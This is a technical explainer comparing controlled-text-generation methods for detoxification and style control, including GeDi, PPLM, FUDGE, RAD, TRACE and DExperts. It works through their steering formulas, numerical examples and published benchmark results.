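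The base model still does most of the computation under GeDi, so a guide of 345 million parameters adds only moderately to the generation time even though it runs twice. The relative increase should be smaller with a larger base model and the same guide. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, list about 6.4 GB of memory for GPT-2 XL and 1.5 GB for one guide.

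These timings leave out simple filtering, where plain GPT-2 XL generates several continuations and a classifier picks the least toxic. GPT-2 XL can generate about eight continuations in the time GeDi needs for five. The human ratings compare GeDi with single drafts from GPT-2, so they don't show whether GeDi or filtering makes better use of the same computing time.

### Later tests by other researchers

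Lorandi and Belz reran twelve controlled-generation systems with the same four sets of prompts and the same random seeds, and graded the output with three classifiers instead of one. They tested sentiment and topic, not toxicity, but GeDi uses the same mechanism for all three. Averaged over the three classifiers, 91.2% of GeDi's texts had the requested sentiment, within two points of the best system. GeDi ranked first, with 97.4%, when a text counted as correct if at least two of the three classifiers detected the requested sentiment. For topic, it scored 84.0%, compared with 84.3% for the best system.

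The individual classifiers' scores varied more for GeDi than for most other systems. For sentiment, GeDi scored 95.0% and 97.6% on two classifiers and 81.0% on the third. It was almost perfect at producing negative text and weaker at positive text. The third classifier was also the one that missed many correct cases when Lorandi and Belz checked it on ordinary reviews, with a recall of only 73%, so its errors may explain some of GeDi's lower score.

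GeDi's fluency looked worse than in the original ratings. Its sentiment texts had a perplexity of 98.9, compared with 29.9 for Plug and Play. Lorandi and Belz prefer another measure, SLOR, which takes a text's log-probability under a language model and subtracts what its word frequencies alone would predict, so that rare words count less against it. GeDi scored 11.5, near the bottom of the range of 10.7 to 13.2, where higher is better. But its texts had the most varied word pairs and triples. Liu and colleagues also measured a high perplexity for GeDi on RealToxicityPrompts.

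Part of that penalty comes from steering itself. In the three-word example, the unsteered model's choices have a perplexity of 2.8 under the base model. At $\omega = 30$ the output is nearly always "plan", which has a probability of only 0.2 under the base model, and the perplexity rises to 5.0, even though "What a terrible plan" is a perfectly good sentence. Any method that moves a model away from its most likely words will score as less fluent under a reference model with similar probabilities, though human raters may disagree. This doesn't explain the whole penalty, because Plug and Play does this too and scored much better on both measures, although it controlled the sentiment of only 73.8% of its texts. *Air-Decoding* (2023) describes a real decline at high strengths, called "Attribute Collapse". As the exponent grows, the model picks more tokens that are likely under the guide but unlikely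 under the base model, and the text becomes less fluent.

GeDi did poorly in a test on newer base models. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the task was to write polite, neutral or impolite text on request, a plain prompt succeeded in 57% of cases and GeDi in 22%, which is below chance for three classes. GeDi's perplexity was 52, compared with 19 for the prompt. For rewriting text to a requested reading level, GeDi and the prompt were almost equal, at 39% and 37%. GeDi was 53% accurate in the toxicity test, but that test also required toxic text on request, so the result is weak evidence about detoxification.

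These figures deserve some caution. GeDi's accuracies for politeness and reading level all match whole numbers of successes out of 77 texts, so a single text would change them by more than a percentage point. An and colleagues were also comparing GeDi with their own method. A result below chance may also mean that the guide was a poor fit, since a guide made for GPT-2 cannot steer Llama, which has a different vocabulary.

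An and colleagues also object to needing a separately trained model. Their method replaces it with a fixed table that lists how typical each token is of the wanted style, and adds a constant to the logits of the most typical candidates. The method scored 77% on politeness. Using the table takes less computation than GeDi's two runs, but it gives a token the same score in every context, whereas GeDi's guide can score "kill" differently after "You should just" and after "This update will".

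## How can an ordinary classifier steer a sentence that is not finished?

GeDi's guide avoids the computation needed to run an ordinary toxicity classifier on thousands of candidate tokens at every step. Another difficulty with such a classifier is that it learned from finished comments, while the text it scores during generation is incomplete. After "You people are", it has only three harmless words to go on, so its score is a poor predictor of whether the finished comment will be toxic.

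As a baseline, Dathathri and colleagues steered text with a small classifier for positive and negative sentiment. They applied the steering rule using the classifier's score for the prefix plus each candidate token, then drew from the five candidates that were most likely after steering. Human raters found the requested sentiment in 18.9% of the texts, compared with 19.3% without steering. But when the program used the same classifier to pick the best of ten finished texts, the figure rose to 41.5%.

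These numbers come from separate rounds of ratings, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the classifier could clearly recognise sentiment in whole texts but was almost useless on fragments. This may be partly because it works on an average over all the tokens so far. After fifty tokens, one new token shifts that average by only about a fiftieth, so all the candidate tokens get nearly the same score.

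### Changing the base model's stored activations

The Plug and Play method (PPLM) avoids having to score candidates one by one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, stores vectors called keys and values in each layer for every token it has processed. Earlier text influences later predictions only through these vectors, so PPLM changes them and leaves the model's weights alone.

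Its classifier is tiny, a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute. The input is the average of the base model's own internal vectors for the text so far. At each step the program does the following:

1. The base model computes probabilities for the next token, as usual.
2. Instead of drawing a token, the program blends the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, weighted by their probabilities. It feeds this blend to the base model as if it were the next token, and the classifier scores the result.
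3. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, gives the gradient. This is the direction in which a small change to the stored vectors would raise the classifier's score most.
4. The program moves the stored vectors a little in that direction, then repeats the calculation, 3 to 10 times in all.
5. The base model computes new probabilities from the changed vectors, and the program draws the next token.

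Write $H$ for the stored vectors and $\Delta H$ for the change to them. Each update is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log P(c \mid H+\Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H}\log P(c \mid H+\Delta H)\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $c$ is the wanted style, and the denominator keeps steep gradients from causing huge jumps. Because the blend contains every token in proportion to its probability, one gradient covers the whole vocabulary.

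If nothing held the updates back, they would soon find odd text that the classifier happens to score highly. PPLM has two restraints against this. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones, enters the gradient with a small weight. The program also mixes the two sets of probabilities before it draws:

$$P_{\text{final}}(x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{changed}}(x)^{0.9}\;P_{\text{original}}(x)^{0.1}$$

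Even an exponent of 0.1 matters for tokens that are very unlikely under the base model. Suppose the updates raise one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 and another's from 0.1 to 0.4. Mixing changes the first token from 1.25 times as likely as the second to only 0.6 times as likely.

The restraints can fail when the step size is too large. When Dathathri and colleagues steered a text about potatoes towards science, using a word list instead of the classifier, the text stayed readable up to a step size of 0.04. At 0.05, the model wrote one sentence about potato chips in the laboratory and then repeated the word "experiment" until the end. One remedy they found was to stop the updates after the first twenty tokens.

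### What the gradients add to reranking

Dathathri and colleagues also tested how much of PPLM's effect comes from the gradients and how much from choosing among several drafts. They gave GPT-2 fifteen neutral openings, such as "The potato" and "The lake", and tried to steer it toward very positive or very negative text. When reranking, they generated ten drafts for each text and discarded the repetitive ones before choosing. Raters judged 90 texts from each version.

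| Version | Requested sentiment, human raters | Fluency (1 to 5) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| Reranking only | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| Gradients only | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| Gradients and reranking | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

Used alone, the gradients worked no better than reranking, and they lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Combining the two worked far better than using either alone. Reranking also recovered much of the lost fluency, probably in part because it discarded repetitive drafts. Perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency, since the version that raters found least fluent had the best perplexity of the four.

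The effect of gradients differed between the two sentiments, which the averages don't show. Plain GPT-2 seldom wrote very positive text (3.7%) but often wrote negative text (34.8%). Gradients alone raised the positive share to 41.5% and the negative share only to 37.8%, so they helped more where the base model rarely produced the wanted style by itself. An experiment on topics gave a similar result. Choosing among the base model's drafts raised the share of on-topic texts only from 11.1% to 15.8%, since this method can't select a text that the model never writes. Gradients alone raised the share to 46.9%.

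The comparison is also biased toward the gradient updates, because the versions did not get equal computing time. Each update needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Ten updates per token therefore make a draft take about thirty times as much computation. With the computation used for ten steered drafts, plain GPT-2 could have written about three hundred, and nobody knows how well the best of those would have scored.

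### PPLM on toxic prompts

To reduce toxicity, Dathathri and colleagues trained the one-layer classifier on Jigsaw's labelled comments and used its gradient to steer the model away from toxic text. They made ten updates per token and did no reranking. Four volunteers labelled the results as toxic or not.

The main result is for ten adversarial prompts, strings of unrelated words that an automatic search had found to provoke racist output from GPT-2. With 50 texts per prompt, steering reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 of 500 (63.6%) to 23 (4.6%). The reduction was large for every prompt.

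The other three prompts were single words naming groups of people. The toxic share fell from 10% to 6% after "Asians" and from 12% to 4% after "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% after "Blacks". With only 50 texts per prompt, that rise is one extra toxic text, and none of the three changes was statistically significant. Across the three prompts, toxic texts fell from 15 in 150 to 10 in 150, which could easily be chance.

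This experiment offers almost no evidence either way for the natural prompts, which are closer to what a user might type. The adversarial result is real but may be weaker evidence about toxicity in general. The search had tuned the adversarial strings to GPT-2's exact internal state, which PPLM alters, so a fair amount of disturbance in any direction might have weakened them. A control with random changes to the stored vectors would have settled this.

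PPLM also does little to account for how the sentence will end. Its classifier scores the text so far plus a blend of possible next tokens, so the score covers only one token beyond the existing text. Dathathri and colleagues call this a greedy approach.

### Predicting how the text will end

In FUDGE, Yang and Klein trained the classifier on every prefix of each training text, from the first token to the full text, and gave each prefix the label of the full text. A toxic comment of fifty tokens that starts with "The" becomes fifty examples, all labelled toxic, including the word "The" alone.

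This sounds like a recipe for noise, but the noise averages out. Suppose 100 training comments begin with "You people are" and 40 of them stay civil to the end. If the classifier gives this prefix a probability $q$ of being non-toxic, its total loss on these examples is

$$-40\log q \;-\; 60\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.4$. Training therefore pushes the classifier towards the share of texts with this beginning that end up non-toxic. That is the factor $P(c \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$ in the steering rule. A classifier trained only on whole comments has no reason to give 0.4 here, since the three words themselves are harmless.

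The difference matters most one or two words before an insult. For example, a base model might assign equal probability to "such" and "right" after the prefix "You are", even if 90% of its continuations after "such" are insults, compared with only 5% after "right".

| Token | Base model | Score for the text so far | Steered by that score | Share that ends non-toxic | Steered by that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
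| such | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| right | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If the guide scores only the text so far, half of all texts continue to "You are such". The guide reacts only when the insult itself is a candidate for the next word, and by then it has to block nine tenths of what the base model would write. The result may be non-toxic, but it uses words the base model rarely writes there. A guide that predicts how the text will end avoids most openings like this while there are still natural alternatives.

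In Yang and Klein's poetry experiment, one line had to end on its tenth syllable with a rhyme for "fear". After seven syllables, "clear" would have rhymed too early, so FUDGE chose "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. FUDGE met all the requirements for completing Shakespeare couplets 44% of the time, while plain GPT-2 and PPLM never did. PPLM's classifier uses internal vectors, while FUDGE's classifiers work on the text itself, and Yang and Klein suspect that metre and rhyme are hard to recover from those vectors.

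In principle, GeDi also makes a prediction about the ending, because its guide learned how toxic and non-toxic comments begin. But GeDi divides the guide's log-probabilities by the length of the text, so the result can't be interpreted this way.

To limit computation, FUDGE scores only the 200 most likely next tokens and drops the rest. The guide is a small recurrent network that processes text from left to right, so each candidate adds just one step. FUDGE uses only the base model's output probabilities, whereas PPLM needs gradients, which GPT-3 users, for example, could not get from OpenAI's service at the time.

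### FUDGE against PPLM and plain weighting

Yang and Klein compared the methods on topic control, borrowing most of the set-up from PPLM's evaluation. Each method wrote three 80-token texts for every pairing of seven topics with twenty openings, 420 texts in all. A list of typical words defined each topic, and FUDGE's guide predicted whether each word on the list would appear later in the text. Since a text about space need not mention every planet, the program reduced the predictions' total weight to what it would be if only four words from the list had to appear.

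One baseline, plain weighted decoding, raised the logit of every word on the list by a constant. PPLM ran without reranking. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared FUDGE with one other method at a time.

| Method | On topic | FUDGE in the same comparison | Fluency (1 to 5) | FUDGE in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 16% | 78% | 4.11 | 4.30 |
| Weighted decoding | 49% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.21 |
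| PPLM | 45% | 74% | 4.05 | 4.16 |

FUDGE scored 29 points higher than PPLM on topic and was slightly more fluent. It finished the whole set in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

Weighted decoding did about as well as PPLM on topic, but only by repeating the listed words. Yang and Klein also counted related words that were not on the list. Texts from weighted decoding contained 0.14 of these on average, compared with 0.22 for plain GPT-2, 0.48 for PPLM and 0.59 for FUDGE. In one FUDGE text about space, "a mysterious ship" appeared before any listed word, and the ship then landed on Earth, a listed word.

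These results apply only partly to toxicity. Steering toward a topic depends mostly on planning ahead, because certain words have to appear eventually. Detoxification has to keep certain words out, and a classifier that doesn't look ahead can still block a slur when it becomes a candidate. Looking ahead should help mainly with fluency and with insults made entirely of ordinary words. Yang and Klein did not test toxicity, though they did use the method to make translations more formal.

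Another problem is that Bayes' rule requires the guide to predict how the base model would finish a sentence, but a guide trained on labelled comments learns how human commenters finish theirs. If commenters turn abusive after "You people are" more often than the base model does, the guide overestimates the risk of toxic text and steers too hard. For poetry and topics, Yang and Klein met the requirement by training on 10 million texts that GPT-2 itself had generated.

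### Keeping the work already done

*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (RAD; Deng and Raffel, 2023) applies the same idea with a stronger guide, a reward model that scores how well a text fits the wanted style. To build it, Deng and Raffel took the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, replaced its output layer with one that gives a single number between 0 and 1, and trained it on 2 million comments with fractional labels from Jigsaw's Civil Comments data.

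As in FUDGE, every prefix counts in training, but later ones count for more. For a comment of $l$ tokens with the label $\hat r$, and a prediction $r_t$ after token $t$, the loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

In a comment of ten tokens, the prediction after the first token has a weight of 1/55 and the one after the last token 10/55. Early predictions are bound to be poor, so the weighting limits their effect on training. Squared error is lowest at the average label, so for each prefix the model learns to predict the average label of comments that begin that way.

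*Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), groups RAD with PPLM as classifier-guided methods and puts FUDGE in a separate group for rules and search strategies. Grouping the methods by what their guiding models estimate would instead put RAD with FUDGE.

The reward model is also one-directional, so, as with GeDi's guide, the program can store the model's internal vectors for the earlier tokens and process only the newest token for each candidate. With 20 candidates per step, a text of 500 tokens then takes 10,000 token computations, compared with about 2.5 million if the whole prefix were reprocessed each time. For $k$ candidates and $m$ steps, the work grows with $km$ instead of $km^2$.

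RAD then adds the reward $\rho$, multiplied by a guidance strength $\beta$, to the logits of the $k$ most likely tokens. This multiplies each of these tokens' probabilities by $e^{\beta\rho}$ before rescaling. GeDi and FUDGE multiply by a probability, possibly raised to a power, so their effect depends on the ratio between two scores, while RAD's depends on the difference. The table shows how strongly each rule favours the better of two candidates.

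| Scores of two candidates | Power rule, exponent 30 | RAD, $\beta = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 5 times | 148 times |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | about a billion times | 148 times |

After a hostile prompt, every candidate may have a low score, and the power rule then makes tiny differences between bad options decisive. RAD gives a gap of 0.05 the same weight whether the scores are high or low. The drawback is that it also steers strongly when both options are fine.

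With 20 candidates and $\beta = 100$, RAD lowered GPT-2 Large's average maximum toxicity from 0.384 to 0.148, while perplexity rose from 11.3 to 13.7. At $\beta = 300$, toxicity fell to 0.099 and perplexity rose to 20.

Deng and Raffel estimate that generating text with GPT-2 Large takes 3.4 times as much computation with RAD, because the reward model runs once for each of the 20 candidates. With GeDi's two runs, it takes 1.9 times as much. RAD adds only 3% to the computation for LLaMA 65B, a Meta model with 65 billion parameters, because the reward model is tiny by comparison. They estimate that PPLM takes 4 times as much computation for any base model, but this assumes one update per token, and Dathathri and colleagues used up to ten. RAD also needs memory for each candidate's stored vectors, which reduces how many texts a machine can generate at once.

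In RAD, the reward model and the base model can have different vocabularies, since the program can turn a candidate text back into words and split it into the reward model's tokens. This works less well than a shared vocabulary. At $\beta = 100$, average maximum toxicity for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fell only from 0.338 to 0.221. Deng and Raffel think the mismatch distorts the rewards, and they recommend using a small model from the base model's family as the reward model.

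### Adding up all the continuations

FUDGE and RAD learn to guess an average over endings. The average itself has a simple definition. For each possible continuation, take its probability under the base model, multiply by the probability that the finished text is non-toxic, and add up the results:

$$P(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \sum_{x_{>t}} P(x_{>t} \mid x_{\le t})\;P(c \mid x_{\le t}, x_{>t})$$

Nobody can compute this sum for GPT-2, because its vocabulary allows about $10^{94}$ continuations of twenty tokens. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) compute it exactly for a much simpler model that imitates GPT-2.

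The imitation is a hidden Markov model, or HMM, which is always in one of 4,096 states. One table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and another gives the probability of each token in each state. The text so far affects what comes next only through the current state, so two texts that lead to the same state have the same expected future. This makes the sum manageable, because the program needs only 4,096 values per step instead of one for every possible text.

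The classifier has to be equally simple, so TRACE gives each token $v$ a fixed weight $w(v)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights of a text's tokens to get the probability that the text is non-toxic. A neutral word has a weight near 1 and a slur has a weight near 0.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the text. Let $E_t(z)$ be the expected product of the weights of all tokens still to come, if the HMM is in state $z$ after token $t$. At the end nothing is left to come, so $E_n(z) = 1$. Before that,

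$$E_t(z) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z)\;E_{t+1}(z')\sum_{v} P(v \mid z')\,w(v)$$

An invented HMM with two states, "calm" and "hostile", shows how this works. The average weight of a token is 0.99 in the calm state and 0.70 in the hostile one. A calm text stays calm with probability 0.9 at each step, and a hostile text stays hostile with probability 0.8.

| Tokens still to come | Expected result from calm | Expected result from hostile |
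|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The value 0.96, for instance, is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.70$. The entries do not depend on the prompt, so the program fills in this table once, before it generates anything.

During generation, the HMM keeps a running estimate of which state the text is in. In the "You are" example, suppose that three tokens will follow the next one, and that "such" would put the text in the hostile state with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.1. The expected results are then $0.7 \times 0.52 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.62$ for "such" and 0.82 for "right". TRACE multiplies the base model's probabilities by these numbers and by each candidate's own weight. This favors "right", although neither word is toxic.

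The product form has an advantage over GeDi's average because its penalty on a slur does not weaken as the text grows. The weights of the earlier tokens are the same for all candidates and cancel out. A slur with a weight of 0.05 therefore becomes twenty times less likely relative to a neutral word, whether it would be the second token or the two-hundredth.

### What "exact" leaves out

The sum is exact, but both of its inputs are approximations. The classifier ignores context, so "kill" has the same weight in "kill the process" and in a threat, and "not an idiot" scores no better than "an idiot". Weng and colleagues measured how closely their classifier matched toxicity scores from Perspective API. Its cross-entropy, a measure of error, was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Answering 0.5 for every text would give 0.693.

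They fitted the weights to GPT-2 Large's continuations, minimising the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual scores. A prediction of 0.5 gives a squared error about seven times as large when the true non-toxic score is 0.1 as when it is 0.9, which makes the classifier stricter about toxic texts. They also stretched the scores before training, so that a text with a 40% chance of being non-toxic counts as 26% and one with a 20% chance counts as almost zero. This steers the model more strongly than Bayes' rule would, much as a high exponent does in GeDi.

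The HMM, the other approximation, was trained on 10 million samples from GPT-2 Large. On a single GPU, generating the samples took 18 hours and training took 2. After that, a new attribute requires only a new list of weights, which takes about ten seconds to fit. Steered generation takes about 1.1 times as long as unsteered generation.

Although its classifier is crude, TRACE did better than GeDi and FUDGE on the toxicity benchmark. Weng and colleagues conclude that a simple classifier with exact look-ahead can match or beat a good classifier with rough look-ahead. That may be right, but the methods differ in other ways too. TRACE's weights come from Perspective scores of GPT-2's own continuations, and Perspective also graded the results, whereas GeDi's guide was trained on human labels of Wikipedia comments. Isolating the effect of look-ahead would require testing TRACE's classifier without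 it.

### A better estimate of the present

An HMM with 4,096 states retains little information about the preceding text. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* gives the example "they fired the coach after just one", where a reader expects "season" or "game" next. Replacing "coach" with "employee" should change that expectation, but the HMM's predictions stay almost the same. If its state barely reflects who was fired, the HMM will also miss much of what makes a sentence likely to become toxic.

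The paper's method, Learning to Look Ahead (LTLA), reuses the internal vector that GPT-2 computes from the prefix when predicting the next token. A single added layer converts this vector into probabilities for the HMM's states, which the HMM uses to compute probabilities for future text, as in TRACE. With this change, "season" and "game" do become more likely after "coach".

LTLA runs GPT-2 once on the prefix, then advances the HMM one step for all candidates together. It uses the same HMM and the same table of expected results throughout. Generation takes 1.14 times as long as without steering. Two more thorough designs would have been too slow. Running GPT-2 on every candidate would take too long for the same reason as running an ordinary classifier on every candidate, and building a new HMM for each prefix would mean recomputing the table after every token.

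LTLA predicts GPT-2's continuations better than a plain HMM. Its perplexity is 10% to 15% lower over whole continuations and 60% lower for the next token, so most of the gain is close to the prefix. Further ahead, the number of hidden states limits the predictions. With 4,096 states, the HMM can carry at most 12 bits of information about the past into the predicted future, however good the added layer is.

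On the toxicity benchmark, LTLA improved only slightly on TRACE, lowering average maximum toxicity from 0.163 to 0.152. Its design suggests two reasons. Steering depends on differences between candidate next words, but GPT-2's vector covers only the text before them, so comparing "coach" with "employee" still relies on one step of the HMM. LTLA also keeps TRACE's classifier, which gives each token one fixed weight, so a better forecast of the words to come does not help the classifier tell a threat from a sentence about software.

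## What changes when a civil model is set against a toxic one?

GeDi runs one language model under two codes and converts the result into a probability that the text is non-toxic. DExperts skips that conversion and uses two separate language models. Liu and colleagues trained an "expert" on civil comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic comments, then added the difference between their predictions directly to the base model's.

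The civil and toxic models both use the whole prefix, so the difference between their predictions depends on context. In the paper's opening example, the toxic model gives "her" more weight than "his" after the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". Both words are harmless on their own, so TRACE's fixed token weights could not show which is riskier here.

### Adding a difference of logits

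At each step, all three models compute logits for the next token. Write $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the civil model's and $z^-$ for the toxic model's. The steered probabilities are

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the guidance strength, unrelated to the learned scale in GeDi's formulas. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and these constants disappear in the rescaling. As *Divergence Decoding* (2026) shows for the same formula, which it uses to make a model unlearn things, adding logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities:

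$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A ratio can be large even when both of its probabilities are tiny. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) encountered this in *Contrastive Decoding*, where they scored tokens by the ratio of their probability under a large model to their probability under a small one. In one example, where "1961" was a sensible next word, the token "NetMessage" had the highest ratio, nearly 40,000, although its probability was only 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. If DExperts' two guides produced such a ratio, a strength of 2 would multiply the token's probability by more than a billion, which could make a nonsensical token more likely than every sensible word.

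Liu and colleagues avoid this by shortening the candidate list before they steer. They apply the nucleus sampling cut-off, here 0.9, to the base model's probabilities and set the logits of all tokens outside the list to minus infinity, so that adding the guides' difference afterwards can't bring those tokens back. This limits steering to tokens that are already likely under the base model. If the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.92, the insult is the only candidate, and steering can't remove it at any strength.

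### What the guides need

The base model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. To steer it, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of GPT-2 models, one civil and one toxic, with 124, 355 or 774 million parameters each. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, specialised set of texts. They trained the civil models on 92 million tokens of non-toxic comments from the Civil Comments dataset, and the toxic models on 10 million tokens of toxic comments. On one GPU, the smallest pair took about three hours to train and the largest about sixteen.

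The method also works with much less data. With 40,960 tokens for each guide, or about 650 comments, three minutes of fine-tuning reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level, and more data helped further. Someone with a different definition of harmful language could therefore label a few hundred examples and train a new pair of guides.

Running the guides adds time to every step. A twenty-token continuation took 0.09 seconds without steering, 0.19 seconds with the smallest pair of guides and 0.33 seconds with the largest.

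The method needs only some of the base model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues steered Ada, a version of GPT-3, through OpenAI's service, which returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens. Toxicity probability fell from 0.52 to 0.11. The method could be applied to Ada because GPT-3 has the same vocabulary as GPT-2. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, object that methods with trained helper models can be costly and may not transfer between model families.

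### Which of the two models matters more

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of DExperts on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, using a steering strength of $\alpha = 2$ in every steered version. The toxic-only version replaces the civil model with the base model, so the logits become $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$.

| Version | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
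| Plain GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Civil model writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Steering with the toxic model only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Both guides, 124 million parameters each | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| Both guides, 355 million | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| Both guides, 774 million | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

Training a model on 1.4 million civil comments and using it alone to generate text barely reduced toxicity. Subtracting a toxic model achieved most of the reduction without any civil examples, but it made the text less fluent and more repetitive. Adding the civil model lowered toxicity further and recovered most of the lost fluency. Liu and colleagues did not test steering with only the civil model, so the table doesn't include its effect without the toxic model.

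The loss of fluency makes sense because the toxic-only version compares a base model trained on web pages with a toxic model trained on comments, so their predictions differ in subject and format as well as in toxicity. Suppose "shareholders" has a probability of 0.001 under the base model and 0.0001 under either comment model. The toxic-only version multiplies its probability by $10^2 = 100$, although the word has nothing to do with abuse. When the civil and toxic models are used together, the preferences they share cancel out, as they do in GeDi. This is why Liu and colleagues included a civil model that covers the same kind of text as the toxic one.

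Smaller guides worked about as well as large ones. The smallest pair led to slightly less toxic text than the largest, but with higher perplexity. The middle pair was nearly as fluent as the largest.

The pattern was different for sentiment. On prompts that GPT-2 continued positively half the time, a model trained on positive movie reviews wrote positive text 80% of the time by itself. Steering by subtracting only a negative model reached 61%, and steering with both models reached 94%. These last two results used different steering strengths, 2.0 and 3.2 respectively, which may explain part of the gap. Still, praise has its own vocabulary, while a non-toxic comment mostly looks like any other comment. A model of toxic text therefore provides more information about what to change than a model of civil text does.

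### A ratio has no ceiling

DExperts and GeDi can start from the same two predictions and still steer differently. This follows from their formulas and is not an experimental finding. Write $r$ for a token's probability under the civil model divided by its probability under the toxic one. At the first token, with both classes equally likely and GeDi's learned scale set to 1, the methods add these amounts to the logarithm of the token's probability:

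$$\text{DExperts: } \alpha \log r \qquad\qquad \text{GeDi: } \omega \log\frac{r}{1+r}$$

GeDi's term is the logarithm of a probability, so it is always negative and approaches zero as a token becomes clearly safe. DExperts' term is positive for any token to which the civil model gives a higher probability than the toxic model does, and it keeps growing with $r$. The next table gives the factor by which each method, at strength 2, multiplies a token's probability before rescaling.

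| Civil probability divided by toxic probability | DExperts | GeDi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.98 |

The two methods treat the toxic token in the first row almost alike. Because of rescaling, only the ratios within a column matter, and for safe tokens these differ widely between the methods. DExperts favours the last token over the neutral one by a factor of 10,000. GeDi favours it by a factor of 3.9, which at this strength can never rise above 4.

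The prompt "What a terrible" from the GeDi example shows what this does to a sentence.

| | idiot | mistake | plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Civil probability divided by toxic probability | 0.11 | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| DExperts, strength 2 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| GeDi, strength 2 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Both methods almost eliminate the insult. In the base model, "mistake" is more likely than "plan" by 3 to 2. GeDi keeps that order, but DExperts reverses it. "Plan" is only somewhat more typical of civil comments, but squaring the ratios is enough to put it ahead.

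At equal strength, DExperts should move further from the base model than GeDi even where there is nothing toxic to avoid, which raises perplexity and can change the meaning. It can also harm grammar. *Air-Decoding* gives an example of steering towards positive text after "The painting", where "good" is ten times as likely under the positive model as under the negative one and "of" is 0.6 times as likely. At strength 2, DExperts' rule would favour "good" over "of" by a factor of 278, and GeDi's by a factor of 6. The shortened candidate list helps because a base model is unlikely to rank "good" highly after "The painting".

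One published sample shows this kind of drift. The prompt describes a woman who took sexy pictures with a man "and watched him". GPT-2 continues with a sex scene. In the DExperts continuations, the man goes about his daily chores at strength 1 and plays drums on a rooftop patio with his band at strength 2.

Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect a ceiling. If 90% of the base model's continuations would end up non-toxic anyway, removing the other 10% can multiply any token's probability by at most $1/0.9$, or 1.11. In general, if $p$ is the chance that the text ends up non-toxic, and the two guides describe the base model's own civil and toxic text correctly, the right factor is

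$$\frac{r}{p\,r + 1 - p}$$

This equals $r$ only when $p$ is zero. DExperts at strength 1 therefore steers as Bayes' rule would if the text were almost certain to become toxic. With $p = 0.9$, Bayes' rule would favour "plan" over "mistake" by 3%, while DExperts does so by 56%.

### Why GeDi's published text is less fluent anyway

When *Air-Decoding* reran DExperts and GeDi on sentiment control, the two methods produced the requested sentiment about equally often, but DExperts' text was more fluent as measured by perplexity (52, against 170 for GeDi; lower is better).

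The strengths explain at least part of this. In the three-word example, DExperts reverses the order of the harmless words when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.92, and GeDi when $\omega$ exceeds 2.6. Krause and colleagues used $\omega = 30$, which gives "plan" 98.5%. GeDi's ceiling also grows with the strength, from a factor of 4 at strength 2 to about a billion at 30. In addition, GeDi's filter ranks tokens by safety, whereas DExperts' list keeps the base model's most likely tokens.

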